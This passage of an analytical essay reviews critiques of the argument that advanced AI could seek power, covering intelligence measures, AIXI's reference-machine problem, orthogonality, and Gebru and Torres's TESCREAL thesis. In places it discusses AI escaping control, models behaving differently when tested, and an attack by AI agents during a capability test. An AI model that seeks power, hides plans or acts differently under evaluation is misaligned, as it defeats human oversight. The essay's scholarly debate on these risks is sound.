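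These are mostly scope and effects objections. Hao's point about the mission is an effects objection to the AI risk argument specifically, since the danger becomes a company's reason to hurry. Control of computing power also bears on premise 5. Segun and colleagues point out that African groups can't easily run complex tests on the most advanced models because they lack the computers. If only a few companies and governments can examine these systems, fewer people might notice that one is getting out of control.

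### African researchers on AI safety

Adams is one of the 25 people who wrote the African agenda, most of whom come from African institutions. They complain that Africans have had too little part in AI safety, and they propose to change the field by joining it rather than dismissing it as a Western concern.

They define AI safety to include existential risks along with social, economic and environmental ones, and describe it as a "socio-technical discourse" about threats to people and the environment. They say the risks of the most advanced models are universal but their distribution and impact will be unequal, and cite Adams's book on the inequality. They then give African examples for the categories in the 2025 international safety report (malicious use, malfunction and systemic risks). Police in Uganda said facial recognition had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists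 fear what a government with a poor human rights record will do with it. In Kenya's 2022 election, altered audio clips and social media bots spread false stories that worsened ethnic tension. AI may also replace outsourced office work, which several African countries had seen as a route to development.

According to an index that Adams helped produce, only 11 of 41 African countries showed any activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Segun and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute, policies based on human rights, public education about AI, an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and an annual forum under the African Union.

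This is evidence against the broadest reading of Ali's theory, that concern about the large-scale dangers of AI mainly serves white people. The clearest counterexample is Adams, who thinks that AI has created something like an empire and also that Africa needs people who study the risks of advanced models.

It is weaker evidence about the fear of an AI takeover, because the agenda hardly mentions one. Its section on "loss of control" is about drones that kill civilians by accident, extremists who might seize AI-enabled weapons, and the Russian mercenaries of the Wagner Group. Ali could reasonably say that when African researchers chose their own priorities, they kept the word "safety" but wrote little about apocalypse. But they may have left it out because more urgent problems filled the paper, and they cite another paper, which one of them co-wrote, on why countries in the Global South should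 care about highly capable AI.

Ali could also dismiss their adoption of AI safety as a sign of Western influence. *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024) warns that others can co-opt decolonial projects, and this does happen. An African institute that only repeated tests designed in London would be an example. But the warning has to be applied case by case. If ignoring AI risk and taking it up both confirm Ali's theory, nothing African researchers do can count against it. The agenda gives a more practical way to judge, because the institute it describes would choose its own research questions, test locally developed models and try to secure enough computing power to evaluate foreign ones. If African governments build it and it can publish results that American and Chinese companies dislike, it will be hard to call it an instrument of white hegemony.

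## Stephen Cave on the history of the idea of intelligence (2020)

Ali connected the fear of AI with five centuries of European power. A year later the philosopher Stephen Cave, who ran a research centre on the future of intelligence at Cambridge, connected it with the concept of intelligence. *The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) examines how people have used this concept rather than what intelligence is, and argues that they have used it to decide who should rule.

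Cave comes closer to the AI risk argument than Ali did. Premise 1 is that AI systems will match or exceed humans at most cognitive work, which seems to assume that minds can be compared on a common scale. Premise 4 is that power will be useful to such systems, and Cave's history might explain why people in the West would expect that even if it were false.

### From Aristotle to the army tests

Plato proposed that philosophers should rule, which was a radical idea. His pupil Aristotle used differences in mental ability to defend the existing hierarchy. He held that men who worked with their minds had more reason than men who worked with their bodies, men more than women, and humans more than animals. He thought the lower group in each case was better off with a master.

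According to Cave, this view lost influence for most of two thousand years, because Christian Europe valued piety above cleverness and justified its kings' rule by appeal to God or inheritance. It returned in the seventeenth century because republicans needed a principle to replace inherited rule and colonial powers needed a justification for conquest and slavery. Europeans ranked races largely by mental ability, and inferred that those at the bottom could not govern themselves or their land.

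The ranking depended on a change in the concept of intelligence. Earlier writers often spoke of "mind" as something that everyone has in full, at least at birth. Intelligence came to mean something that some people have more of than others, and nineteenth-century scientists tried to measure it. They first tried measuring skulls, which failed. Francis Galton then argued in *Hereditary Genius* (1869) that mental ability was inherited and determined success in life. He also invented the word "eugenics" and thought the poor should have fewer children for the good of the race.

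Alfred Binet designed the first test resembling a modern IQ test in France in 1905 to find children who needed special education. The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) describe it in *Universal Intelligence* as 30 short everyday tasks, such as counting coins and naming parts of the body. American psychologists who were active in the eugenics movement turned the test into a way of ranking everyone. One of them, Lewis Terman of Stanford, published his version in 1916 and predicted that experiments would reveal "enormously significant racial differences" in intelligence.

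During the First World War this group tested 1.75 million American soldiers. Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results in a 1923 book that ranked the "Nordic" race highest and Black Americans lowest. Cave writes that Brigham's work contributed to racial segregation and to immigration laws that kept out many Jews from eastern and central Europe just as Nazism was growing. Brigham later admitted that his analysis of racial differences was baseless.

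Brigham's ranking was wrong because the analysis behind it was bad. The politics of the time helps to explain why so many people accepted it. Cave keeps these two points apart. He takes no position on whether general intelligence exists, says that past abuse does not discredit the whole science of testing, and does not want people to give up the word "intelligence". Legg and Hutter, who know some of the same history, think that standard tests reliably measure something and predict academic performance well. Both views could be right, since people can use an accurate measurement to excuse cruelty.

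### Why a superior mind is expected to rule

Cave suggests five ways in which this history may still affect thinking about AI. The best documented is about who works in the field. He cites a study by Sarah-Jane Leslie and colleagues that found fewer women and African Americans in academic disciplines whose members believe that success takes brilliance. Two others, about hopes that AI will fix the climate and worries about lawyers' jobs, are not relevant to the five premises.

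For centuries, privileged people in the West have said that the more intelligent are natural masters. Cave's most relevant suggestion here is that someone brought up with that idea will easily imagine a more intelligent machine enslaving them. He adds that affluent white men have the most to lose, because superior intelligence was their claim to be in charge. A superintelligence would force them to give up either their position or the belief that justified it. People they already oppress might be less worried.

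This is a cautious debunking argument. Cave says the history makes the fear "easier to understand", but never says that the fear is mistaken. In *AI vs IQ*, a review of a book on the technological singularity, he writes that he "used to be a sceptic" about the idea, largely because of the quasi-religious awe surrounding it. Unlike Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in later work, he doesn't claim that the movements around advanced AI descend from eugenics.

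Even a bolder version of Cave's argument would not address premise 4, which is only about whether power is useful. Aristotle claimed that the intelligent are entitled to rule, but someone who thinks nobody deserves to rule can still accept premise 4. A burglar who can pick any lock has no right to the house, but the owner still has a reason to worry about him. Cave's history may explain why films about robot uprisings are popular. To weaken premise 4, he would need to show that its defenders infer the usefulness of power from the right to it, and Carlsmith, for one, does not make that inference.

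Cave's stronger criticism is of the importance that AI researchers attach to intelligence. In 2014 Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark, Stuart Russell and Frank Wilczek wrote that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. Cave quotes the psychologist Ian Deary, who says that intelligence tests do not measure creativity, wisdom, leadership, charisma or social skill. People get power through some of these qualities. A forecaster therefore can't infer from a machine's brilliant test results that it could outmanoeuvre a government, and has to show separately that it can persuade, organise and deceive.

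### White robots and general intelligence

Cave and his colleague Kanta Dihal took up the racial side of this history in *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), which argues that people in the English-speaking West mostly picture intelligent machines as white, often in both colour and race. On 13 April 2020 they ran two Google image searches in a browser that hid their search history and location, and most of the humanoid figures they found were white plastic or had European features. Film robots, from the Terminator to Ava in *Ex Machina*, follow the same pattern.

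People readily assign a race to robots. In experiments by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, between 53% and 70% of participants gave a robot the race suggested by its colouring, although they could have answered that race did not apply.

Cave and Dihal's main explanation is that white Western culture associates intelligence, professional work and power with white people, so it portrays machines with these attributes as white. They apply this to general intelligence in particular, arguing that Western thought has treated white men's reasoning as universal and everyone else's as limited by body and culture. Adam had made a similar complaint about Cyc, whose designers treated the beliefs of a middle-class professional man as common knowledge.

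Cave and Dihal accept that machines may be white partly because white designers make them white by default. They think this is not a full explanation, because white authors have often made aliens non-white. Their example is Ming the Merciless, the villain of *Flash Gordon*, a conquering emperor drawn as an East Asian stereotype. But Ming fits poorly with their claims that a white audience cannot imagine Black machines surpassing it, and that when white people imagine "superior beings" overtaking them, the beings do not look like races they have classed as inferior. Ming's creators imagined a powerful non-white conqueror. Cave and Dihal could answer that Ming is dangerous without being superior, but then they would need to distinguish danger from superiority without relying on the character's colour.

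Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) objected that the essence of AI is "the automation of mathematics and logic", not oppression. This largely misses the point, since Cave and Dihal were writing about how people portray AI. Park's *More than Skin Deep* (2021) was friendlier and asked for more attention to how gender and other variables combine with whiteness in the design and marketing of AI.

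The paper supports a scope objection. Cave and Dihal worry that these images draw attention to the risks for white middle-class men and away from the people whom automated decisions already harm. They don't argue that the images make general intelligence impossible, and premise 1 isn't about what the machines will look like.

### Intelligence as a performance

The scholar Blair Attard-Frost goes further and challenges attempts to define intelligence independently of anyone's values. The argument appears in the first chapter of *Queer Reflections on AI* (2024), a collection edited by Michael Klipphahn-Karge, Ann-Kathrin Koster and Sara Morais dos Santos Bruss. "Queering" a definition here means exposing the values assumed in it and asking which other values might replace them.

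Attard-Frost defines intelligence as "value-dependent cognitive performance". On this account, to judge how intelligent a customer service chatbot is, someone has to decide what counts as good service, choose a way to measure it, and consider the customers and designers who make the service work as well as the chatbot itself. If the values or the measure change, the same behaviour may no longer count as intelligent.

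The chapter applies this to John Carroll's model of human intelligence, which has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory below it, and many narrow abilities below those. Carroll derived the model from decades of test results. Attard-Frost objects that he extrapolated from a few standardised tasks that people did alone to everything a person might do, although people normally think with help from phones, colleagues and interpreters. This is a reasonable warning against reading too much into a test, and it applies to AI too. But if people who do well on one test tend to do well on others, that is a fact about the results, whatever values led psychologists to choose the tests.

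The discussion of Alan Turing's imitation game is less reliable. Attard-Frost says the computer in the game must tell a man from a woman. In Turing's version, a human judge does that, and the computer replaces one of the players trying to fool the judge. The chapter is more reliable on Turing's remark that a machine built to enjoy a dessert would be "idiotic". Turing was assuming that a machine ought to be useful.

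One of the chapter's examples supports the AI risk argument. The chapter cites Patrick Crogan's worry about "emergent stupidity", which is close to premise 5. He describes armed forces automating decisions until the process is too fast and complicated for people to control reliably.

### Legg and Hutter's measure, term by term

Attard-Frost names Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter as researchers whose definition of intelligence depends on values without saying so. They are a good test, because they set out to define intelligence without relying on any culture or species. They begin with the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

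Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that looks at everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
- μ is an environment, meaning a rule that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. A game of chess is one environment.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. No environment pays out more than 1 in total, so V lies between 0 and 1.
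- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment to a chosen computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means adding up the weighted rewards over all the environments of this kind that a computer program can describe.

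The result, Υ(π), is the agent's universal intelligence. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because no program can work out K in every case.

The weights are needed because there are infinitely many environments, which cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they think an intelligent agent prefers simple explanations. Their example is the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue it with 10, but the formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, which in effect rewards a preference for simplicity.

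Suppose there are only two environments, chess and a button game in which an agent earns a reward whenever it presses a different button from last time. On the first reference machine, the button game takes 3 bits to describe and chess takes 6, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/64. (The numbers are invented, and real chess would take far more bits.) A generalist learns the button game quickly but plays chess poorly. A specialist plays perfect chess but is nearly useless at anything else.

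| Agent | Reward in button game | Reward in chess | Score on first machine | Score on second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.103 | 0.038 |
| Specialist | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.028 | 0.127 |

The generalist's score on the first machine is 0.8/8 + 0.2/64, or about 0.103, and the specialist's is 0.1/8 + 1/64, or about 0.028. Legg and Hutter wanted this kind of result. They say that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion, would score below a very basic program that can learn a little about almost anything.

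On a second reference machine, which has the rules of chess built in, chess takes only 3 bits to describe and the button game takes 6. Neither agent has changed, but the specialist now scores more than three times as much as the generalist.

Legg and Hutter knew about this. They pointed out that switching machines lengthens any program by at most the length of a translator between the two, which is fixed. But a fixed length can still reverse a ranking, as three bits do here. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple, and acknowledged that nobody had found an elegant way to choose one.

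### An agent that is afraid of hell

Eight years later, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how serious the problem can be. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible universal intelligence. AIXI starts with the weights in the formula as its beliefs about which environment it is in, updates them as it learns, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

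Leike and Hutter start with any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, however pointless, such as always pressing the left button. They describe an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the rule. If the agent ever breaks it, the agent receives no reward for the rest of time, which they call going to hell. They then choose a reference machine that makes this environment very simple to describe, so that AIXI initially assigns it a probability of, say, 99%.

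AIXI can't find out that it is wrong. While it presses left, the hellish environment looks exactly like a normal one, so no observation can make that environment less likely. Pressing right would show which one it is in, but AIXI expects less than 0.01 from doing so, because it puts the chance of any reward at only about 1%. It therefore keeps pressing left unless it comes to expect almost nothing from that either, even if pressing right would in fact have earned it a large reward.

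The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of reference machine. An AIXI built for one reference machine can score close to the minimum on another, and any rule that a computer can follow scores close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective". Hutter had helped to invent the measure, so hostility to it can't explain the result.

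This is a mathematical version of part of what Attard-Frost says. A single score for intelligence depends on how much each task counts, and even a formula that covers all computable environments requires that choice. Favouring simple environments is also a choice. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to simplicity as a reason for their definition.

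The result does not support the political part of the criticism, because a reference machine is in effect a programming language, and preferring one to another does not favour Europeans. Leike and Hutter describe the worst cases as "unlucky or adversarial" choices, and it is hard to see why anyone would design a language around a fear of taking the wrong action. If most reasonable choices produce similar rankings, the ranking may still be useful.

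### Whether the risk argument needs a single scale

The AI risk argument doesn't depend on Υ or any other universal measure of intelligence. A system that was better than people at hacking, making money, persuading officials and planning would be dangerous even if nobody could agree on how intelligent it was. Carlsmith's version of premise 1 covers only tasks like these.

Cave's history illustrates how a group can gain power over others by being better at a few things that matter in a conflict, without being superior in any general sense. Cave and Dihal note that better weapons and transport were necessary for European conquest, and that Europeans then pointed to them as proof of a right to rule. The weapons were effective even though they proved no such right.

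Leike and Hutter's result suggests some care with premise 4, the claim that power is useful for "most" goals. Whether the claim is true depends on how we count goals, and a perverse way of counting could make power useless for most of them. This is a reason to prefer Carlsmith's treatment of the premise as an empirical claim about the systems people are likely to build. Those systems will have goals related to the work people want done, and money, access and time help with much of that work.

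Whether one number describes today's models well is a separate, practical question. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into its Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single score. Such a score is more informative the more consistently models that do better on one test also do better on others. It can't show that the tests cover everything important, which was Attard-Frost's complaint about Carroll. Two models with the same score may also have different weaknesses.

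A single score also hides unevenness in a model's abilities. The gold-medal mathematics systems, for example, had trouble counting the objects in a picture. This matters for premise 1 because a system might lack an ability it needs to take power. That is only limited reassurance, since a system that can't count the chairs in a photograph may still be able to break into a bank's computers.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

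Some critics think a more intelligent machine would be safer. Cambridge Blog's *Warning Intelligence Not Included* (2017), which cites Cave's work on intelligence and domination, argues that the immediate danger comes from autonomous systems with too little intelligence. A machine needs intelligence to notice that somebody is manipulating it, cope with surprises and learn what other people value. The post still accepts that people should be wary of giving truly intelligent systems autonomy in the longer term.

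In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon turned a related thought into an objection to the whole argument for AI risk. They say the usual argument has two parts. One is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point humans lose control. The other is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

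According to Müller and Cannon, the first part relies on general intelligence of the kind humans have, which includes the ability to question whether one's goals are worth pursuing. The second relies only on instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given end. The conclusion follows only if "intelligence" has the same meaning in both parts, but they argue that at least one part is then false.

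This objection challenges a premise, and it is more precise than anything in Cave. The natural reply is that instrumental intelligence is enough for both parts. Finding security flaws, predicting what guards will do and hiding a plan all involve finding means to an end. A system that did them well enough could escape control without evaluating whether its goal was worthwhile.

Müller and Cannon can answer that a system unable to reflect on its goals would be too limited to defeat humans. That might be true, but it is a prediction about what machines can do, and logic alone won't settle it. Reflection also might not make AI safer. A con artist may understand why fraud is wrong and use that understanding to choose his victims. Reflection would make a system safer only if the system changed its goals because of what it understood, and that would depend on how people had trained it, which is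 the subject of premise 3.

Müller and Cannon accept that a merely instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly, but they deny that this would have anything to do with superintelligence. That disagreement matters less than it sounds for deciding whether to worry, because the five premises require a system to be good at getting and keeping power, but not to be wise.

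## Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres on eugenics and the pursuit of AGI (2024)

Cave showed how people have used the idea of intelligence to justify ruling others. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres add a claim he did not make, that today's AI companies inherited this practice. Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms, says Google fired her over her concerns about language models. She later founded the research institute DAIR. Torres is a philosopher and former longtermist who has written a history of ideas about human extinction. In 2024, Gebru and Torres argued in the online journal First Monday that the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most of what human minds can do, grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics movement.

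Gebru and Torres also argue, on engineering grounds, that nobody can properly test a system with no defined use. This argument could be right even if their historical account were wrong.

### Seven movements and what connects them

Gebru and Torres named the source of the AGI race the TESCREAL bundle, after the initials of seven movements. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* describes them for general readers:

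- Transhumanism holds that people should use technology to change their bodies and minds until they or their descendants are "posthuman".
- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement. Its institute opened in 1988 and combined hopes of limitless growth in intelligence with a faith in free markets.
- Singularitarianism expects AI to improve itself until it far surpasses people. Ray Kurzweil predicts this for 2045.
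- Cosmism adds the settlement of space and, eventually, the re-engineering of the universe. Its modern version comes from Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who popularised the term AGI.
- Rationalism is the community around LessWrong, which tries to improve human reasoning.
- Effective altruism began with global poverty and later turned to the far future as well.
- Longtermism gives great weight to the far future, because far more people could live then than live now.

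Torres explained the origin of the acronym in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 public conversation with Gebru. They kept having to list several movements after each person's name, which was making the paper unmanageable. Their main example was Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s and helped found longtermism. His Oxford institute also shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Most of the labels fit Eliezer Yudkowsky as well.

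The movements also share donors. Elon Musk and Peter Thiel funded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, which set out to build AGI. Gebru says the AI company Anthropic received hundreds of millions of dollars from Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The reading list on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* includes a Politico report about a $665 million gift from a cryptocurrency tycoon to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict rules on AI. Shared funding is good evidence of a social network, but it does not show a shared plan, because some of the money went to people who were building AGI and some to people who wanted to restrain them.

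The evidence for shared ideas is better than some critics of the acronym suggest. The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, defends most of these movements but thinks the concept can help confused outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths. Someone who knew only these conclusions would miss that both men assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that minds descended from ours should spread among the stars.

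Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) similarly warns that sceptics about AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. Describing a bundle of overlapping groups is useful, but you can infer very little about someone's view of space colonies from their donating to malaria charities on an effective altruist's advice.

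### From eugenics to AGI

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves, according to the summary of their paper in Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025). The first followed Francis Galton and tried to change a population over many generations by influencing who had children. The second came after the development of genetic engineering, which raised the possibility of altering people within a single generation. Its supporters say they have abandoned the prejudices of the first wave, but Gebru and Torres doubt it.

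They link the waves of eugenics through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres says the early transhumanists wanted to go beyond perfecting the human stock and create a superior species.

Globaia collects Gebru and Torres's evidence that the old eugenic attitudes survived. In 1996, leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence on the movement's mailing list. In 2002, Bostrom's list of existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the worry that less intelligent people have more children, though he expected other developments to make it irrelevant. Several prominent people in these movements have approvingly cited Charles Murray, whose work on race and IQ Gebru and Torres regard as scientific racism. The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a score called PELTIV, which estimated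 how much a person might contribute to the long-term future. According to Carla Zoe Cremer, who criticized the field from within alongside Luke Kemp, a candidate with an average IQ of 100 would have lost points. People working on AI scored highest, and people working on poverty or climate change scored low.

The claim of descent has three links of unequal strength. Huxley's career is strong evidence that transhumanism came partly from eugenics. The link from transhumanism to AGI is also fairly well supported. Goertzel, who co-wrote the first book on AGI, said he wanted to create "transhuman AGI", and Gebru says this direct connection surprised her.

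But Gebru and Torres also claim that these ideologies drive the AGI race today, while accepting that many people who work on AGI do not hold them. To establish this, they would have to show that the race would be much slower without the people who do. That is plausible for the years around 2010, when few ordinary investors would have funded a laboratory devoted to AGI, but less plausible now. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and investors can want to profit from such systems whatever they think about posthumans.

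The third link in the argument connects inherited attitudes to present harm. DAIR says that racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups. The quotations show that some influential people held such views. They don't show how common those views are, which a survey could measure, or how the views influence a product. An algorithm for screening job applicants can discriminate because of its training data, regardless of its designers' views.

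DAIR's reading list also has an article on how eugenics shaped statistics. Galton pioneered the study of correlation, and researchers who look for racial bias in algorithms routinely use correlations. An idea's descent from eugenics is a reason to check whether something objectionable came with it, but not enough reason to reject it. In the case of PELTIV, something objectionable apparently did come with it.

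### A system without a defined job

The engineering argument does not depend on Huxley or Galton. It goes roughly like this:

1. To show that a product is safe, engineers test it for the uses and conditions they have specified.
2. The makers of an AGI want it to perform any task, so they cannot specify its uses and conditions.
3. They therefore cannot design tests that establish what people should and should not use it for.
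4. Engineers should build systems with well-defined purposes instead.

Testers of a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays can decide which patients and machines it has to handle and how many mistakes are acceptable. A general assistant may get a question about pneumonia and then a request to write software for a bank, and its makers can't list everything people will ask. The training data also makes testing harder. Jaiswal reports that people who build models from very large data sets are less likely to document or understand what the data contains.

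Some organisations already act in line with this reasoning. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, organisations that predict crime, insurance claims or child maltreatment mostly use simple statistical methods that are decades old. A major reason is safety, because it is hard to anticipate all the conditions in which a complex model will operate.

One reply to Gebru and Torres is that testers can look for dangers instead of checking uses. For example, they can test whether a model will help someone attack a power station, whatever the model is for. Such tests are worth doing, but they find only the dangers that somebody has thought of. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 began during a test of the agents' abilities, which supports Gebru and Torres's suspicion that general systems will surprise the people testing them.

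Their remedy is less convincing as a complete answer, because a system with a defined purpose can still be unsafe. The Knight Institute's own example of a testing failure is a tool for predicting sepsis, which had a very clearly defined task and had seemed accurate in internal tests. A narrow system can also be dangerous because of its purpose, as an autonomous weapon is. And general systems are easier to test in some settings than in others. A hospital could restrict an assistant to drafting letters and test that use, although the model might still have abilities that the hospital never examined.

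On premise 3, about whether training instils the intended goals, Gebru and Torres's argument supports the people they criticise. If developers can't test how a system will behave across all its uses, they can't confirm that it has the right goals either. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes the problem harder because even for a use its makers had specified, a system might pass the test and then behave differently in practice.

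Following the recommendation would also remove much of the danger. If everybody built only well-scoped systems, premise 1 would probably be false, because nobody would build machines to match people at most cognitive work. But advising people not to build such machines doesn't mean they won't, and the historical half of the paper suggests that some very rich people will ignore the advice.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) reach a similar recommendation while relying less on history. In a position paper for a leading machine learning conference, they argue that the emphasis on AGI makes it harder for researchers to give well-motivated answers about what their field should pursue. They cite Gebru and Torres, but a reader could accept their conclusion without having a view on eugenics.

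### Torres on whether AGI could kill everyone

Torres discussed the danger directly in a 2023 Truthdig article, *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* Torres distinguishes the ordinary meaning of "existential risk", human extinction, from Bostrom's technical sense, which includes anything that would prevent humanity from fulfilling its long-term potential. Bostrom once described that potential as reaching nearly the greatest possible economic productivity and control over nature.

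Torres rejects the technical sense because it assumes that this future is worth having. Bostrom has estimated that 10<sup>58</sup> digital people could one day live in computer simulations, and Torres does not think it would be a tragedy if they never existed. The article criticizes such visions for leaving out what Muslims, feminists, disabled people or Afrofuturists might want, and what would be good for other animals. This scope objection applies to Carlsmith's judgement about what makes a catastrophe existential, but not to the five premises.

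Torres says that people should of course care about extinction in the ordinary sense, but that how concerned they should be depends on how plausible it is. Torres finds no plausible account of how an AGI could kill everyone. Bostrom imagined tiny factories all over the world releasing nerve gas at the same moment. Yudkowsky imagined artificial bacteria that spread through the air, settle in everyone's blood and kill them at a chosen time. Torres thinks such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence and that these stories don't provide any.

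One defence is that a superintelligence would have technology as far beyond us as an airliner is beyond a Neanderthal, so our failure to imagine its methods proves little. Torres answers that this amounts to magic, and that if a machine can do things nobody can comprehend, we can't sensibly say whether it would destroy us.

That answer has some force, but it would also rule out predictions that people can make reliably. A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without being able to predict the moves. Torres could reply that the beginner knows the rules and the grandmaster's record, whereas nobody has a record of superintelligences fighting humanity. So defenders should give evidence about specific abilities rather than relying on the word "superintelligence". Torres also suggests that arguments about what an AGI would try to do may fail because humans made them. If so, arguments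 that an AGI would be safe fail for the same reason.

The demand for a method of killing everybody is also stricter than the AI risk argument requires, because the argument's conclusion includes permanent disempowerment. A system might keep power with stolen money, control of computer networks and people willing to work for it, none of which needs new physics. Torres's objection therefore weakens the most extreme version of premise 5 but has little effect on the rest. The article doesn't examine how training could produce the wrong goals, which Carlsmith's argument relies on heavily.

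A second defence relies on expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it is. If 10<sup>58</sup> future people are at stake, reducing the chance of extinction by one part in 10<sup>40</sup> would be worth 10<sup>18</sup> lives, far more than the number of people alive. Torres replies that, by the same reasoning, it would be foolish to sneeze if a stranger claimed that your next sneeze would blow up the universe.

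Torres is right to distrust this calculation. Gebru heard a version of it more than a decade ago, when someone back from an effective altruism conference told her that even a minute chance of a hostile superintelligence outweighed everything else. But Brennan points out that people who reorganise their lives around AI generally expect it long before 2100, and don't think the danger is as small as one in a billion. Carlsmith's first estimate was 5%. If a catastrophe killed all 8 billion people now alive, a 5% chance of it would mean an expected loss of 400 million lives, without counting anyone unborn. A reader can reject longtermism entirely and still find that figure alarming, in which case the dispute is over whether 5% is anywhere near right.

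### How Torres came to reject the field

Torres has changed sides more than once. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, an interview by Sirius, Torres recalls first encountering transhumanism in the mid-2000s, being very critical of it, and writing a critique that became their second published paper. Torres later joined the longtermists. The 2018 chapter that the hoax paper quoted dates from that period and still treated control of superintelligence as a central problem.

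When Gebru asked how the change came about, Torres gave three reasons. They had begun reading scholars who were not white men and found the longtermist vision impoverished by comparison. They had studied population ethics, the part of philosophy about how many people there should be, and found the arguments for longtermism weaker than they had hoped. They had also read about utopian movements that turned violent, and saw in longtermism the same vision of a perfect future and the same belief that good ends justify harsh means.

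These are reasons to reject longtermism, and the third is a serious effects objection, but none of them makes it less likely that an AI system would seek power. Torres explains their change of mind about that in the article on extinction. They had found the arguments "somewhat convincing" until recently, but now thought nobody could explain how the killing would happen. That reason deserves an answer on its merits. It would be unfair to attribute it to the influence of Torres's new friends, just as it would be unfair to explain Yudkowsky's fear that way because of the friends he has long had.

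Torres's later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, presents the bundle as a single movement that dates from the early 1990s and has been enormously influential in Silicon Valley since about 2015. Calling it a movement makes the thesis stronger but also more open to Brennan's complaint that its members disagree.

### Replies from effective altruists and transhumanists

Brennan mainly argues that the real disagreement with longtermists is about facts. Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. For anyone who gives great weight to future generations, that is a reason to do much more about the climate than governments do now. Longtermists put AI first because they think it is more likely to kill everyone. If they came to share Torres's view of AI, they would change their priorities without changing their philosophy.

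Brennan also denies that longtermists neglect living people, though their arithmetic might suggest they would. Large funders divide their money between present and future needs. Philosophers in these movements usually treat the paradoxes about tiny probabilities as problems to solve, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, has consistently told them not to take harmful jobs. This reasonably answers the charge that the movements are fanatical in practice. It is less reassuring about whether their principles are fanatical, because Brennan admits that nobody can say exactly where to stop following the arguments.

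Brennan then turns to Torres's own proposals, which have included slowing or halting technological innovation and ending economic growth. Torres has also proposed ending attempts to control nature, which would kill premature babies who depend on ventilators. Torres criticises Yudkowsky for supporting a treaty that could be enforced by military strikes, but also supports a moratorium on AI research, and Brennan asks how anyone would enforce that without the threat of force. Torres should answer that question, but an unattractive alternative does not make Torres's criticism wrong. Brennan also concedes that Torres may hold these views less strongly than the wording suggests.

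The essay also contradicts itself. Brennan first says the disagreement is about facts, then ends by saying it is "entirely and exclusively" about what utopia should look like. The first description fits the argument over AI much better, because two people with the same idea of a good society can disagree about whether a machine will seek power.

Brennan does not answer the charge about race and IQ, which other effective altruists had already faced. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist message he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned it and said that effective altruism rests on the belief that all people count equally. That belief is plainly incompatible with first-wave eugenics, but people don't necessarily live up to it, and PELTIV suggests that at least one organisation was willing to experiment with ranking people.

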